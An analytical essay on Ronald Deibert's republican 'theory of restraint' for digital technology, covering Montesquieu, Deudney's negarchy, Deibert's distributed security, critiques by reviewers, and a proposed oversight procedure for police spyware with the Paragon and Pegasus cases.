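# Ronald Deibert's theory of restraint: republican political thought applied to technology

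## Deibert and the republican tradition he draws on

Ronald Deibert is a Canadian political scientist who studies how governments and companies use digital technology to watch, censor and manipulate people. He teaches at the University of Toronto, where in 2001 he founded the Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates these practices and publishes its findings. His theory of restraint concerns how a free society should govern digital technology. Its core is that no government or company should hold power over digital communications unless somebody outside it can check that power, and that citizens should use technology with more self-restraint. He sets out the theory most fully in *Reset* (2020), which he wrote for that year's Massey Lectures, an annual series on CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. He does not claim to have invented the principle. He writes in *Reset* that people have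 thought about security and liberty for a very long time, and that the problems of social media do not call for a new "cyber" theory.

Deibert came to study the internet partly through arms control. The Citizen Lab's list of his publications includes two reports written for the Canadian government, in 1993 and 1994, on using satellites to verify that states keep their disarmament treaties. The Lab does something similar for the internet, collecting evidence from outside about what powerful organisations would prefer to keep hidden. *Rebooting Democracy* (2021), a review of *Reset* in the *Journal of Democracy*, says that few social scientists had done as much as Deibert to expose the internet's dangers, and notes that surveillance companies had harassed the Lab for it.

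### Power as a check on power

"Republican" here refers to a tradition of political thought, running from ancient Greece and Rome to the American founders, that seeks liberty by dividing and checking power, not to the American party. Its thinkers have a low opinion of rulers. Deibert chose a sentence from Montesquieu's *The Spirit of Laws* (1748) as an epigraph for *Reset*: "every man invested with power is apt to abuse it". Montesquieu's remedy is that "power should be a check to power". On this view, somebody else must have both the means and a motive to stop rulers from abusing power, and it is no use looking for better rulers or asking the present ones for promises. Montesquieu proposed a separation of powers, in which different bodies make the law, execute it and judge cases under it. A body that did all three could write an oppressive law, enforce it, and then acquit itself.

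Deibert traces the idea from Polybius to "Publius". Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BCE, attributed Rome's success to its constitution. The consuls commanded the armies, but the Senate controlled their supplies and the people voted on their treaties, so each could frustrate the others. He contrasted this Rome with tyranny, which rules by fear, and anarchy, in which the mob does as it likes. The same two dangers reappear two thousand years later in the theory Deibert borrowed. "Publius" was the pen name of Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay, who wrote *The Federalist* in 1787 and 1788 to defend the proposed American constitution.

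Publius also changed the tradition by arguing that a republic could be large. Earlier republicans generally thought that self-government worked best in small, homogeneous states whose citizens had strong civic virtue. As an essay in The New York Review of Books explains, *The Federalist* argued that such republics tend to destroy themselves through faction. Madison proposed a large republic with so many factions that no single one could easily take over, and with offices arranged so that each holder's ambition would check the others'.

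The historian J. G. A. Pocock traced much the same tradition as Deibert, from Polybius through Cicero and Machiavelli to the English republicans of the seventeenth century. But *Liberty, Metaphor, and Mechanism*, a history of the phrase "checks and balances", uses Pocock as the example of how historians have failed to think about that idea. This is a reason for some caution about treating the tradition as continuous. Deibert's argument does not need the lineage to be exact, because he takes from it a principle of design that can be sound whether or not Polybius and Madison meant the same thing by it.

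Readers can easily mistake Deibert's republicanism for Philip Pettit's, which is better known among philosophers today. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, so people are unfree whenever somebody has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does so. The usual example is a slave with a kindly master. Pettit later added the idea of "counter control" to explain how interference can occur without domination, a change Dzoba examines in *Guarding Against Imperium*. In *Republican Authority*, Trojan (2019) contrasts Pettit's school, which derives legitimate authority from individual freedom, with early modern writers such as James Harrington and Montesquieu, who cared more about the design of constitutions and the manners of citizens.

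Deibert belongs with the older group. When he explains what he means by republican thought, in a 2012 policy paper and in Deibert (2018), *Toward a Human-Centric Approach to Cybersecurity*, his notes cite the political scientist Daniel Deudney, not Pettit. Suppose a telephone company could read every customer's messages but never has. The customers are already less free by Pettit's definition, while on Montesquieu's reasoning they are in danger because somebody at the company or in the government will sooner or later use the capability. Montesquieu's claim is a prediction about how people behave, so the actual abuses that the Citizen Lab documents count as evidence for it.

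### Deudney's *Bounding Power*

Deudney published *Bounding Power: Republican Security Theory from the Polis to the Global Village* in 2007. Deibert already knew Deudney's work, having written a chapter on American military satellites for a 1999 book that Deudney co-edited. In a review, Kupchan (2007) counted *Bounding Power* among the most important recent books on international relations theory, and in 2010 it shared the International Studies Association's prize for the book of the decade.

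In *Bounding Power*, Deudney disputes the two schools that dominate international relations. Realists think that states must compete for survival because they have no common ruler. Liberals put more hope in trade, law and democracy. According to Princeton University Press's summary, Deudney sees both schools as fragments of a single older theory, which republicans worked out while writing about republics.

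In that older theory, people are secure to the extent that something restrains others from attacking them. Inoguchi's (2008) review of *Bounding Power* describes two sources of restraint. Some restraints are material, such as a mountain range or the absence of advanced weapons, and people have to construct the others. Where people have constructed none, there is anarchy, the lack of any authoritative order, and anyone may attack anyone. Thomas Hobbes's remedy was hierarchy, or order through subordination, in the form of an absolute sovereign. But a sovereign strong enough to stop all private violence is also strong enough to attack the subjects, and nobody could then stop the attack. For Deudney, security therefore requires avoiding the extremes of both anarchy and hierarchy.

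Deudney calls the alternative "negarchy", an order that the parties create by restraining one another, not by submitting to a moderately powerful ruler. The American founding is the high point of his account. The states gave up making war on each other and set up a common government, which they divided internally so that it could not dominate them. A reviewer on the blog *The Long View* thought the book's most shocking claim was that Publius, not Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace*, deserved credit for the ideas behind the late twentieth-century peace among developed countries.

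Anarchy between two peoples separated by an ocean is fairly safe as long as neither can cross it. Once ships, bombers or missiles can cross it, the same anarchy becomes deadly, and people have to build the restraint that geography used to supply. Each such advance in technology enlarges the area within which mutual restraint is necessary. Deudney argues that nuclear weapons have extended that area to the whole planet, and he concludes that security now requires a world government, though one built of mutual restraints.

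Inoguchi admired the book but doubted that its world government could be achieved. Deudney does not make clear how one would come about, and the likely routes involve violence or a rigid hierarchy, the two things the theory is meant to prevent. Inoguchi asks who would persuade the nuclear powers to give up their weapons, and whether the United States would act like Elizabeth I, who established absolute rule over England's medieval powers. This is a serious objection to using the theory as a programme, because the strongest party has to accept limits before anyone can impose them. Deibert's version has the same problem. The diagnosis could still be right, since the two dangers can be real even if nobody knows how to avoid both.

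### Distributed security

Deibert applied the theory to the internet in *Distributed Security as Cyber Strategy* (2012), a paper for the Canadian Defence & Foreign Affairs Institute. He was responding to Canada's first cyber security strategy, which the government had released in October 2010 with 90 million dollars in funding over five years. Deibert thought the strategy was thin because it listed threats and agencies without explaining what Canada ought to secure, or why. He holds that security is always for someone and for some purpose, so a cyber strategy has to start from political philosophy, whereas engineers tend to treat security as patching faults.

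Much of the paper seems to illustrate Deudney's point about distance. An email from one Toronto address to another may pass through the United States, and potentially through an American eavesdropping facility. In 2009 Deibert and his colleagues exposed GhostNet, an espionage network that had infected 1,295 computers in 103 locations, including embassies and foreign ministries. The paper also describes both of Deudney's dangers. Cybercrime flourishes because criminals act globally while police jurisdiction ends at national borders, and states are drifting into an arms race in which attacks are cheap and hard to trace. Governments respond by handing the problem to secretive security agencies or by trying to bring the network under territorial control.

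His alternative is distributed security, a model for protecting the internet through many overlapping authorities, none of them in sole control. Deibert sums it up as "mixture, division and restraint" and cites *Bounding Power* for the tradition behind it. He used the same formula in *Black Code*, his 2013 book on surveillance and cybercrime, and E-IR's review of *Black Code* takes the terms one by one. Mixture means that different kinds of actor take part together. Division means that none of them controls the rest. Restraint is the oversight of agencies and companies so that they do not misuse what people have entrusted to them, and the reviewer reports that Deibert thought it the most consequential of the three and also the most vulnerable. (In *Reset* "restraint" became the name for the whole principle, which is how the word is used from here on.)

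The model suits the internet partly because private companies own most of it, it runs on decentralised cooperation, and no single authority could engineer the behaviour that keeps it working. Deibert therefore begins his strategy for Canada by giving the Canadian government a "sharply limited role". It should set out a vision, provide suitable regulation and protect basic rights. Police, armed forces and intelligence agencies keep their missions, but they do not run the whole system.

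A limited role is not the same as a small one, and several of his recommendations would take a good deal of legislation:

- **Intelligence agencies** should face more oversight. Deibert saw a contradiction in asking closed organisations to lead the defence of an open network, and argued that when so much private data is in circulation these agencies need more checks and balances than before. Ten months later newspapers began to publish the documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency, which made the point rather better than a policy paper could.
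- **Privacy** should count as part of security. Criminals threaten it, but Deibert thought the greater risk lay with the companies that hold people's data in several countries at once and increasingly have to share it with the authorities. He wanted a larger role for Canada's privacy commissioners.
- **Companies** should have to disclose data breaches promptly. Sony and Citigroup had both delayed, and Verisign had taken two years.

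He also asked democracies to consider the example they set. The Canadian government had shelved Bill C-30 for the moment, but by his reading it would have forced internet providers to disclose customers' emails and browsing without a warrant, and let the state install its own surveillance equipment on their networks. He argued that a country that does this at home helps to justify it elsewhere. He worried particularly about the internet's centre of gravity moving to the South and East, where he thought republican and liberal traditions were much weaker. Inoguchi points out in a review of Deudney that many non-Western countries have republican ideas in their own histories, which is a useful corrective to this view.

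Deibert hoped for "norms of mutual restraint" between states. Since nobody can ban code, and attackers can hide, he looked to treaties that regulate conduct in a shared domain, such as those on Antarctica and outer space. His best working example was a police operation in April 2011, when the FBI and the US Justice Department worked with a non-profit, the Internet Systems Consortium, to dismantle Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers that criminals had used to steal an estimated $100 million. They obtained a court order, replaced the servers that controlled the network, and sent the infected machines a command that disabled it. The operation showed mixture, because public agencies worked with a non-profit, and restraint, because they obtained a court order. But nobody asked the owners of the machines for permission, and Deibert admits that such operations can turn into vigilantism unless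 they are transparent and accountable.

Deibert's major disagreement with Deudney is over world government. Deudney's argument leads to it, but Deibert (2012), in an article for that year's G8 summit at Camp David, wrote that concentrating the governance of cyberspace in a single global body, at the United Nations or anywhere else, makes no sense. He preferred "stewardship", in which everyone who uses the network shares responsibility for it. In an essay for the 2012 Cyber Dialogue conference, he called for a combination of good political structures and ethical behaviour. The ethical behaviour includes self-restraint by citizens, which is close to the civic virtue that older republicans insisted on.

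Deibert returned to the subject in 2013 with "Divide and Rule", an article on republican security theory, and a longer paper, *Bounding Cyber Power*, whose title borrows from Deudney's. According to the Citizen Lab's summary, "bounding" has two meanings. State power in cyberspace was growing by "leaps and bounds", and the first half of the paper covers the national security concerns that drove this growth and the international tension that came with it. To bound power is also to limit it, and the second half covers ways to do so while keeping the network secure and open. *Black Code*, published the same year, gives an idea of the steps he had in mind: checks and balances on agencies and companies, agreed limits on what states may do to one another, and networks of citizens who monitor all the centres of power. He gave universities a special place as the "ultimate custodians of cyberspace",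 because their researchers have academic freedom and the skill to look inside the technology.

The E-IR reviewer was not persuaded that any of this could work, objecting that Deibert does not explain what would make the powerful comply or who would hold the overseers to account, and that universities that depend on corporate money make doubtful custodians. This seems too harsh on domestic policy, since a parliament can pass a breach disclosure law or strengthen a privacy commissioner by ordinary statute, and courts can enforce it. The reviewer has a point about international policy, close to the one Inoguchi made against Deudney. Deibert rules out a central authority, so he has to rely on states restraining one another, and in 2012 the states with the most capable hackers had little reason to start.

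## The argument for restraint, premise by premise

In *Reset*, Deibert spends four chapters on what has gone wrong with digital technology and one on what to do about it, but he never formally sets out the argument connecting them. The numbered steps below are a reconstruction of that argument, and each has a clear basis in the book or in interviews he gave about it.

1. People who hold power tend to abuse it.
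2. Digital technology has greatly increased the power of states and companies to watch people and steer their behaviour.
3. The safeguards against abuse have not kept pace.
4. Neither going offline nor reforming the technology piece by piece is enough.
5. Therefore the states and companies that hold this power must face checks from outside.

Premise 1 comes from Montesquieu. It requires only that some officials and executives will abuse their power and that nobody can reliably identify them beforehand. It can be true even if most are decent.

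The conclusion also depends on Deibert's unstated premise that outside checks do less damage than the abuse they prevent. Most of the good objections to *Reset* are objections to this premise. The five steps also do not show that citizens should restrain themselves, which Deibert treats as the other half of the principle. According to The Varsity's *the price of our digital ecosystem* (2020), his last Massey lecture paired policy restraints on companies and governments with personal restraints on people's emotions and internet habits.

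### Watching and steering

Deibert supports premise 2 with four "painful truths", one per chapter, and presents them as a synthesis of other people's research. Social media companies make their money by collecting and exploiting personal data, a business model that Shoshana Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism. Because people who stay longer give up more data, engineers design the platforms to be addictive, and sensational content holds attention best. The same data, along with the insecure devices that carry it, has given governments a "great leap forward" in their ability to spy on and control people. The technology also depends on mines, factories and power stations that damage the environment. Larry Diamond's review, *Rebooting Democracy*, repeats the book's estimate that communications use seven per cent of the world's electricity.

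The environmental chapter does not support premise 2, since a data centre can run on coal power without giving anybody power over its users. It fits better with the case for consuming less. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (Deibert, 2019), an article that anticipates much of the book, listed only three painful truths and left out the environmental one.

The power of governments and companies to watch people is easy to document. The Citizen Lab found that Saudi Arabia had used spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group to track, in real time, the messages and movements of Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident who was planning an online campaign with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Saudi agents murdered Khashoggi in 2018. The 2019 article describes a journalist who installed an app from one of Facebook's partners and found that it could reach personal information about hundreds of the journalist's Facebook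 friends and nearly 300,000 friends of friends.

The power to steer is harder to establish. Deibert's best evidence is an experiment that Facebook ran in January 2012, in which it held back positive or negative posts from the news feeds of more than 689,000 users without asking them. People who saw fewer posts of one kind wrote fewer of that kind themselves. The effect was very small, and it doesn't show that Facebook could change how people vote. Deibert also cites a German study that found more violence against refugees in towns with heavy Facebook use than in otherwise similar towns. Violence is a much more serious outcome, but the towns may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

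Deibert acknowledges this difficulty in *Reset*. He trusts controlled experiments on individuals, but warns that effects such as political polarisation are far harder to separate from other causes, and that single-cause theories of society are almost always wrong. Following the Canadian theorists Harold Innis and Marshall McLuhan, he prefers to think of media as environments in which some practices thrive and others decline. Innis argued, for instance, that the early medieval Church benefited when Europe lost its supply of papyrus, because copyists had to undertake the laborious transfer of old texts to parchment and favoured Christian writing over pagan. Similarly, people spread lies long before Facebook, but they can spread them further when an algorithm promotes whatever gets attention.

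This is a sensible way to think, but it is still a causal claim. If social media favour disinformation, there would be less of it without them, or it would do less damage, and that is as hard to test as before. Deibert has not always been so careful. In 2019 he wrote without qualification that social media "are driving the spread of authoritarian practices".

The uncertainty matters less for claims about surveillance than for claims about steering. A government that can secretly read anybody's messages needs a check if premise 1 is true, whatever it has done with the power so far. Similarly, the requirement that police get search warrants doesn't depend on statistics about burglary by officers. But if recommendation algorithms turn out to polarise voters only slightly, the case for restricting them on that ground is weak. The capacity for abuse alone also doesn't establish how much we should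 give up for restraint. It seems enough to justify warrants and inspections, which impose fairly small burdens, but dismantling the business model behind services that billions of people use for free would require better evidence of harm than Deibert has.

### Old safeguards and half-measures

Deibert usually states premise 3 by saying that governments have twenty-first-century policing powers under twentieth-century safeguards. In the Munk School's *In Conversation with Ron Deibert* (2020) he added the nineteenth century, and by January 2021 he was calling the safeguards "Victorian-era". The premise is too loose to test as a general statement, because safeguards differ a great deal between countries, and Deibert himself praises the European Union's data protection law.

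He is more convincing on particular safeguards that have failed, above all consent. Companies are allowed to collect personal data largely because users have agreed to their terms of service. Deibert reports that one software firm offered $1,000 at the end of its terms to see whether anybody would read that far. After four months and 3,000 downloads, only one person had claimed the money. Commercial spyware had hardly any safeguards to begin with. When he wrote the book, more than five hundred companies were selling surveillance tools in an almost unregulated market.

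Premise 3 is also the one that legislatures could make false. If they updated the law, Deibert would have less to criticise. He did not think the law had caught up by November 2025, when the Citizen Lab's *Cyber's Role in the Rapid Rise of Authoritarianism* (2025) summarised an interview in which he described a "golden age of surveillance" and said that some sort of government regulation was ultimately necessary.

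Premise 4 covers two ways out that would make external checks unnecessary. One is for people to leave the platforms. Teenagers say they cannot quit Facebook without losing their friends, and many organisations make social media the easiest way to reach their services. Leaving also gives limited protection, because apps can track people even when they are not using them, and police cameras can record people whether or not they have an account. Deibert does not want a general retreat, because he thinks people need a global communications network to deal with climate change, among other things.

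Companies could also improve themselves a little at a time. Deibert argues that this will have negligible effects because the changes that matter cost the companies money. When news broke in July 2018 that Twitter was deleting about a million fake accounts a day, its share price fell sharply. That year, well after the scandal over Russian interference in the 2016 election, researchers posing as Russian trolls bought political advertisements from Google, paying in Russian currency and giving a Russian postal code.

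Deibert dismisses "a handful of regulations" along with voluntary reform, yet he then proposes regulations himself. In *Retreat, Reform, Restraint*, the final chapter of *Reset*, he answers that existing proposals lack a common framework and sometimes contradict one another, so a single principle is needed. But a principle as broad as restraint cannot settle many of those disputes. Breaking up a company and supervising it closely both restrain it, so someone who accepts restraint still has to choose between them on other grounds. Premise 4 is more plausible as a claim about who does the reforming, since a company can undo the reforms it makes voluntarily.

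### Friction

The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, published an interview with Deibert in January 2021, days after a mob stormed the US Capitol and just after Facebook, Instagram and Twitter suspended Donald Trump's accounts. The article treats the suspensions as an example of "friction", meaning anything that deliberately slows the use of power or the spread of information. Courts slow governments, regulators slow companies, and the suspensions slowed a president who had been able to reach his followers instantly. Much of this framing is the interviewer's, but Deibert himself used the word "friction" about WhatsApp.

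WhatsApp encrypts its users' messages, so it could not find and delete the ones that incited killing. Deibert explained that it instead "introduced friction" by limiting the size of groups and the number of times people could forward a message. The Herald connects these limits with the genocide in Myanmar. In his 2019 article, Deibert quotes the journalist Jacob Weisberg, who connects Myanmar with Facebook Messenger, and WhatsApp with India, where mobs lynched people over false rumours of child abduction. India is the better match, because in 2018 WhatsApp stopped users there from forwarding a message to more than five chats at once, when people elsewhere could still forward to twenty. If one person in each chat passes a rumour on to as many new chats as the limit allows, the fourth round of forwarding reaches 160,000 chats with a limit of twenty, but only 625 with a limit of five. Someone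 determined to spread a rumour can get round the limit by forwarding in batches, but most people will not bother.

Slowing a rumour may also work better than correcting it. Deibert told The Herald that fact-checking is like pest control, a job that has to go on for ever. But he had earlier cited research suggesting that refuting a rumour directly can help it spread, because the refutation repeats it.

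Neither measure was an external check on the company that took it. WhatsApp could raise its forwarding limits without anyone else's approval. The suspensions checked Trump from outside, and to that extent they are a good example of power checking power, but nobody was checking Twitter, whose executives made the decision under the company's own rules. Elon Musk restored Trump's account within weeks of buying Twitter in 2022. Deibert later told Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the new management had loosened the platform's constraints in a desperate attempt to increase engagement.

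Friction has drawbacks wherever it comes from. A forwarding limit delays a flood warning as much as a lynching rumour, and it hinders the activists Deibert wants to protect. A warrant requirement gives a kidnapper a little more time. Deibert wrote *Reset* in the first months of the Covid pandemic, when governments were taking emergency powers to monitor people's health and could plausibly say that weeks of scrutiny would lead to deaths. The Roman republic dealt with this problem by appointing a dictator in emergencies, with few of the usual checks but a term of no more than six months. This worked for a long time, until Sulla and Caesar ignored the limit. A similar arrangement seems right for digital powers. An agency that cannot wait for permission could act first and answer for it soon afterwards, provided that somebody else decides when the emergency is over.

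### From a limited state to strong regulators

If companies cannot check themselves, somebody else must, and by 2021 Deibert looked mainly to the state. He told The Herald that the industry "desperately needs regulation" and that only governments could provide it. He wanted independent oversight bodies with "real teeth" that could go inside companies, examine their proprietary algorithms and impose large fines. The article compares these bodies to food inspectors. In 2012, by contrast, his idea of distributed security gave the Canadian government a sharply limited role. He urged it to champion the grassroots bodies of engineers, companies and users that kept the internet running.

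The change is smaller than it looks. He already wanted a law on data breaches and stronger privacy commissioners in 2012, and in an interview with Vanguard, a Canadian magazine, he rejected the choice between rule by security agencies and "some kind of anarchy". He accepted public authority so long as it had checks and balances. At that time he feared the state most, and he often described companies as under pressure from governments, dozens of which were demanding access to the encrypted network of Research in Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry. According to a summary by the Citizen Lab, he gave states the job of supporting institutions that protect individuals in his 2018 article on human-centric cybersecurity. By 2019, after the scandals over Brexit, the 2016 American election and Cambridge Analytica, he had concluded that the companies' own business model was a large part of the problem,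 and he called for independent agencies with real power over them.

So Deibert kept the same principle but changed his view of who held the dangerous power. In 2012 he also put a good deal of faith in cooperation among the people who run the network, but his later work shows much less of that faith.

Deibert remains wary of regulators. In a 2021 profile by the University of Toronto, he said that the big risk was "wrongheaded regulation, or regulation used as a disguise for something else", because in some countries internet regulation means censorship and spying. The powers he wants regulators to have make this a serious worry, since officials who can inspect a recommendation algorithm can also press the company to demote the opposition's posts. Deibert seems to rely on a distinction between rules about how companies handle data, which he favours, and rules that expose or silence speakers.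 He opposes making social media users reveal their identities, for example, because that would endanger whistleblowers and dissidents. The distinction is useful but imperfect, because he also wants the law to treat defamation online as it does offline, and governments that dislike criticism often use defamation law to suppress it.

### Who restrains the restrainers?

Cristina D'Amico raised a general form of this worry in a 2020 review for rabble.ca, a left-wing Canadian news site. If restraint means institutions that limit power, D'Amico asks, "Who would restrain the restrainers?" This is a good question about a chain of command. If one regulator watches the companies and a second watches the first, either the chain never ends or it ends with someone nobody watches.

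Mutual checks avoid this because they run in a circle. In Diamond's summary of *Reset*, citizens must restrain government and government must restrain the corporations. Nobody is at the top, so no final guardian is needed. This answers D'Amico's question as a matter of logic.

A circle of checks works only if its members want different things. Madison relied on rival ambitions, but governments and technology companies often have the same interest in surveillance. Deibert himself asks why a government would build its own surveillance machine when the private sector already provides one. The circle also depends on citizens to restrain the government, which is supposed to restrain the companies. If premise 2 is right about steering, companies can influence those citizens, so the more powerful Deibert believes the technology is, the less he can rely on the circle to hold.

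He therefore needs some people in it who have no stake in the data, and he looks for them in universities and civil society. D'Amico reports that Deibert's conditions for universities are more public money, more investment in the arts and humanities, and academic freedom for research funded by outside grants. The Citizen Lab is his working example, and its experience shows that such a watchdog is vulnerable to lawsuits. Netsweeper, a Canadian company whose internet filters the Lab had found in Yemen and elsewhere, sued Deibert personally for three million dollars. He told York that he could not speak publicly about the company for several months. Netsweeper then withdrew the suit, and the Lab published a large report on its products. Deibert had tenure and the support of the university's lawyers, but he thought that losing would have ended his career.

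Universities also cannot order anybody to stop. They can expose an abuse, but somebody with power has to act on it. For example, the Lab has captured the hidden software flaws that spyware companies use to break into iPhones and reported them to Apple, which can then repair them. Apple has its own commercial reasons to do so. This is the kind of mutual restraint Deibert has in mind, with a university and a company together checking the spyware industry and its government clients.

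Deibert's other answer is civic education. He told The Herald that checks and balances are not enough without "people who understand what it means to be a citizen". In the University of Toronto profile, he describes civic virtue as restraining one's appetites and respecting other people, and he would apply it to users who abuse each other on Twitter. This reliance on self-restraint is hard to reconcile with his claim that the platforms are addictive. He cites a study in which most students from ten countries failed to go a day without media, and it is hard to see how a civics class would change that. Deibert does say it is wrong to put the burden on ordinary people. Education might still help in the long run by producing voters who care whether anyone is watching the regulators, but the design of the platforms probably has to change first.

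D'Amico's other objections concern politics more than logic. She writes that liberalism cannot theorise power, that liberal republics have often excluded many people from civic life, and that the same tradition defends the private ownership and market expansion that produced the problem. Navneet Alang, who reviewed Deibert's book for the magazine *Quill and Quire*, suspects that digital capitalism has co-opted both liberalism and republicanism, and wonders whether they are worth saving. The charge about power is overstated, since power was a central concern for Montesquieu and Madison. But they were thinking mainly of public office, and a company's owners get their power from property. Deibert has moved some way towards his critics. He told York that the troubles of social media are symptoms of wider problems that "really boil down to capitalism, at its core", and added that nobody really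 knows how to get out of it.

D'Amico's most useful criticism is that Deibert leaves out labour, because he could accept it without giving up anything. She points out that organised workers have historically been one reason corporations accept limits. Employees know what their company is doing, and they can refuse to do it. Deibert's 2019 article discusses Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was secretly developing for China and that would have identified its users to the security agencies. About 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest after the press revealed the project in 2018, and the company later abandoned it. Politicians and human rights groups were also attacking Dragonfly, so the staff do not deserve all the credit. Employees in general cannot be relied on either, because many own shares in their company and benefit from its business model.

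## What restraint would require of governments, platforms and AI developers

Deibert makes most of his practical proposals in the final chapter of *Reset*. Nearly all of them need legislation, and he wants it to bind governments as well as companies. According to the Herald's interview with him, intelligence agencies and local police would keep their power to watch people if only industry faced new rules. He proposed a Data Platform Accountability Act that would constrain both governments and companies and that other Western countries could copy. The interview doesn't include the Act's clauses, but the measures in *Reset* suggest what it might contain.

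It makes sense for one law to restrain both companies and the police because each one's power adds to the other's. A company that may not keep records of people's movements has none to give the police, and requiring the police to get a judge's permission for such records leaves companies with fewer government customers for them.

### Limits on governments

Deibert's strictest measures concern commercial spyware. According to Larry Diamond's review, *Rebooting Democracy*, he asks for "strong restraints" on its use by security agencies, with legislative and civic oversight to keep that use "necessary, limited, and proportionate". Using spyware is necessary if nothing less intrusive would work, limited if officers confine it to a particular person, period and kind of data, and proportionate if the crime is serious enough to justify reading the contents of somebody's phone. These tests would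 rule out much of the current use but still allow some.

Deibert also wants existing oversight agencies to have more authority and larger budgets, and democracies to heavily restrict exports of these tools to authoritarian states. A privacy commissioner can do little to check an agency without both the power to compel answers and the money to hire engineers who understand them. More recently, according to the Citizen Lab, he warned in a Lawfare essay that the Trump administration may authorise private firms to carry out offensive cyber operations. That would give companies a power that governments are supposed to use only under supervision.

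*Why are social media companies under so much scrutiny?*, an article in the student newspaper The Strand, summarises Deibert's reply to people in a democracy who feel unconcerned because they have nothing to hide. He argues that a later government may use today's records against people who broke no law at the time. He also points to abuses by democratic governments, such as the Canadian federal police's misconduct in the 1970s and the CIA's LSD experiments on prisoners in the 1950s. The first point seems stronger, because voters who trust the present government cannot judge the one that will hold the files in twenty years.

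### Limits on companies

Deibert's proposals for companies start from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which among other things limits the transfer of personal data to third parties without the user's consent. Diamond describes Deibert's proposals as such laws "on steroids". They would restrict what kinds of data companies may collect, how they store it and for how long. Companies would have to anonymise and fully encrypt any data they kept. They could share it, especially with governments, only under the oversight of independent bodies, the inspectors Deibert described to The Herald, which could impose meaningful punishments.

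The limits on collection matter most. Almost nobody reads terms of service, so a law that relies on consent will not restrain much, whereas a flat prohibition works even if users click "agree" to everything. Anonymising is the weakest measure, since a record of where a phone is at night and during working hours usually identifies its owner.

Deibert also favours end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. In Deudney's terms this is a material restraint. Like a mountain range, it protects people whether or not officials are decent. Governments dislike it for the same reason, and in May 2024 Deibert and his colleague Kate Robertson wrote in *The Globe and Mail* that Ottawa wanted the power to create secret backdoors in Canadian networks. But if the police cannot read messages in transit, they have to break into the sender's or recipient's phone, which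 requires spyware. Supporters of strong encryption, including Deibert, therefore also need a policy on police hacking.

Deibert is much more cautious about making platforms responsible for speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law of 1996, shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. Diamond reports that Deibert opposes lifting this protection because he fears that doing so would harm free speech and competition. Both fears are reasonable. A platform that could lose a lawsuit over any post would delete everything that looked risky, including true accusations against powerful people. Facebook could afford the lawyers and moderators it would need, but a small rival probably could not.

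Recommendation algorithms are a harder case, because the company itself decides what to promote. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not fully protect TikTok from a lawsuit over its algorithm, which had recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl who then died attempting it. This suggests a compromise that Deibert could accept, in which platforms would stay immune for hosting a post but could be held liable for promoting it. But every feed has to order posts somehow, so somebody would have to decide which ways of ordering count as promotion. Inspectors with access to the algorithm seem better placed than a jury to make that decision.

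Diamond calls Deibert's programme compelling but partial, and wants more detail on how to regulate algorithms. The criticism is fair, because Deibert says who should inspect algorithms and that fines should follow, but is less clear about what would make an algorithm fail inspection.

### A police force buys spyware

Suppose a city police force wants to use spyware to investigate a kidnapping gang that communicates through encrypted messages. Deibert provides tests for such a case but not a full procedure. The table shows one way to turn his tests into a procedure, with a different body responsible for each stage.

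| Stage | Who checks | What they ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The elected body that funds the police, advised by the privacy commissioner | Have less intrusive methods failed? Who else does the vendor sell to? |
| Warrant | A judge with an independent technical adviser | Which phone, which data, for how long, and for how serious a crime? |
| Use | An inspector from outside the police | Do the spyware's logs show that officers kept to the warrant? |
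| Disclosure | The court that issued the warrant | Is there still a good reason not to tell the target? |
| Vendor's exports | The export authority in the vendor's own country | Have the vendor's other customers used the product against journalists or dissidents? |

None of these bodies could do the whole job alone. A judge sees one application at a time and may not notice that the force has made forty. The city council sees what the police spend but not the individual cases. The inspector needs logs that the police cannot alter, because software that controls a phone may be able to add files as well as copy them, and a defence lawyer will want to know that nobody added any.

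Disclosure is the easiest stage to neglect. People who never learn that the police hacked their phones cannot complain, so mistakes at the earlier stages stay hidden. The target should be told after a fixed period unless the court extends it, and the force should publish a yearly count of its operations. The city doesn't control the last stage, because another country licenses the exports. But it can refuse to buy from a vendor with a bad record, so the question of exports also comes up at the purchase stage.

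Practice in 2025 and 2026 fell well short of this. In the United States, the main check on spyware purchases was an executive order that President Biden signed in March 2023. It barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed significant security risks to the government or that foreign governments were likely to misuse, but it did not bind city police. In September 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports migrants, signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, a spyware company founded in Israel. The White House soon paused the contract to review whether it complied with the order. ICE lifted the pause at the end of August 2025, under President Trump, although the order was still in force. The buyer and the reviewer both answered to the same president, so the order provided no check from outside the executive branch.

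Paragon's spyware, Graphite, had by then caused a scandal in Italy. In January 2025 WhatsApp told roughly ninety users that they had been targeted with it. They included Francesco Cancellato, the editor of an Italian news site, and activists who rescue migrants at sea. The Citizen Lab confirmed infections on two activists' phones and, in June, on the phone of one of Cancellato's colleagues. The Italian parliament's intelligence committee concluded that the country's intelligence services had lawfully targeted the activists but found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato, which left open who had.

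By the table's criteria, the Italian case looks reasonable at the warrant stage and bad at the next two. The targets learned of the hacking from an American company, and even a parliamentary committee could not account for all of it. Export controls like those Deibert proposes in *Reset* would not have helped much, because Paragon advertised that it sold only to democracies, and Italy is a democracy.

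Similar cases have appeared outside Italy. In March 2025, the Citizen Lab reported possible links between Paragon and the Ontario Provincial Police, in the lab's own province. In September 2026, working with the SHARE Foundation, it found NSO Group's Pegasus on the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student protest movement (*Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist*, 2026). Serbia holds elections and is a candidate for EU membership. Export restrictions should therefore depend on how a buyer uses the product, because a list of authoritarian countries will miss cases like these.

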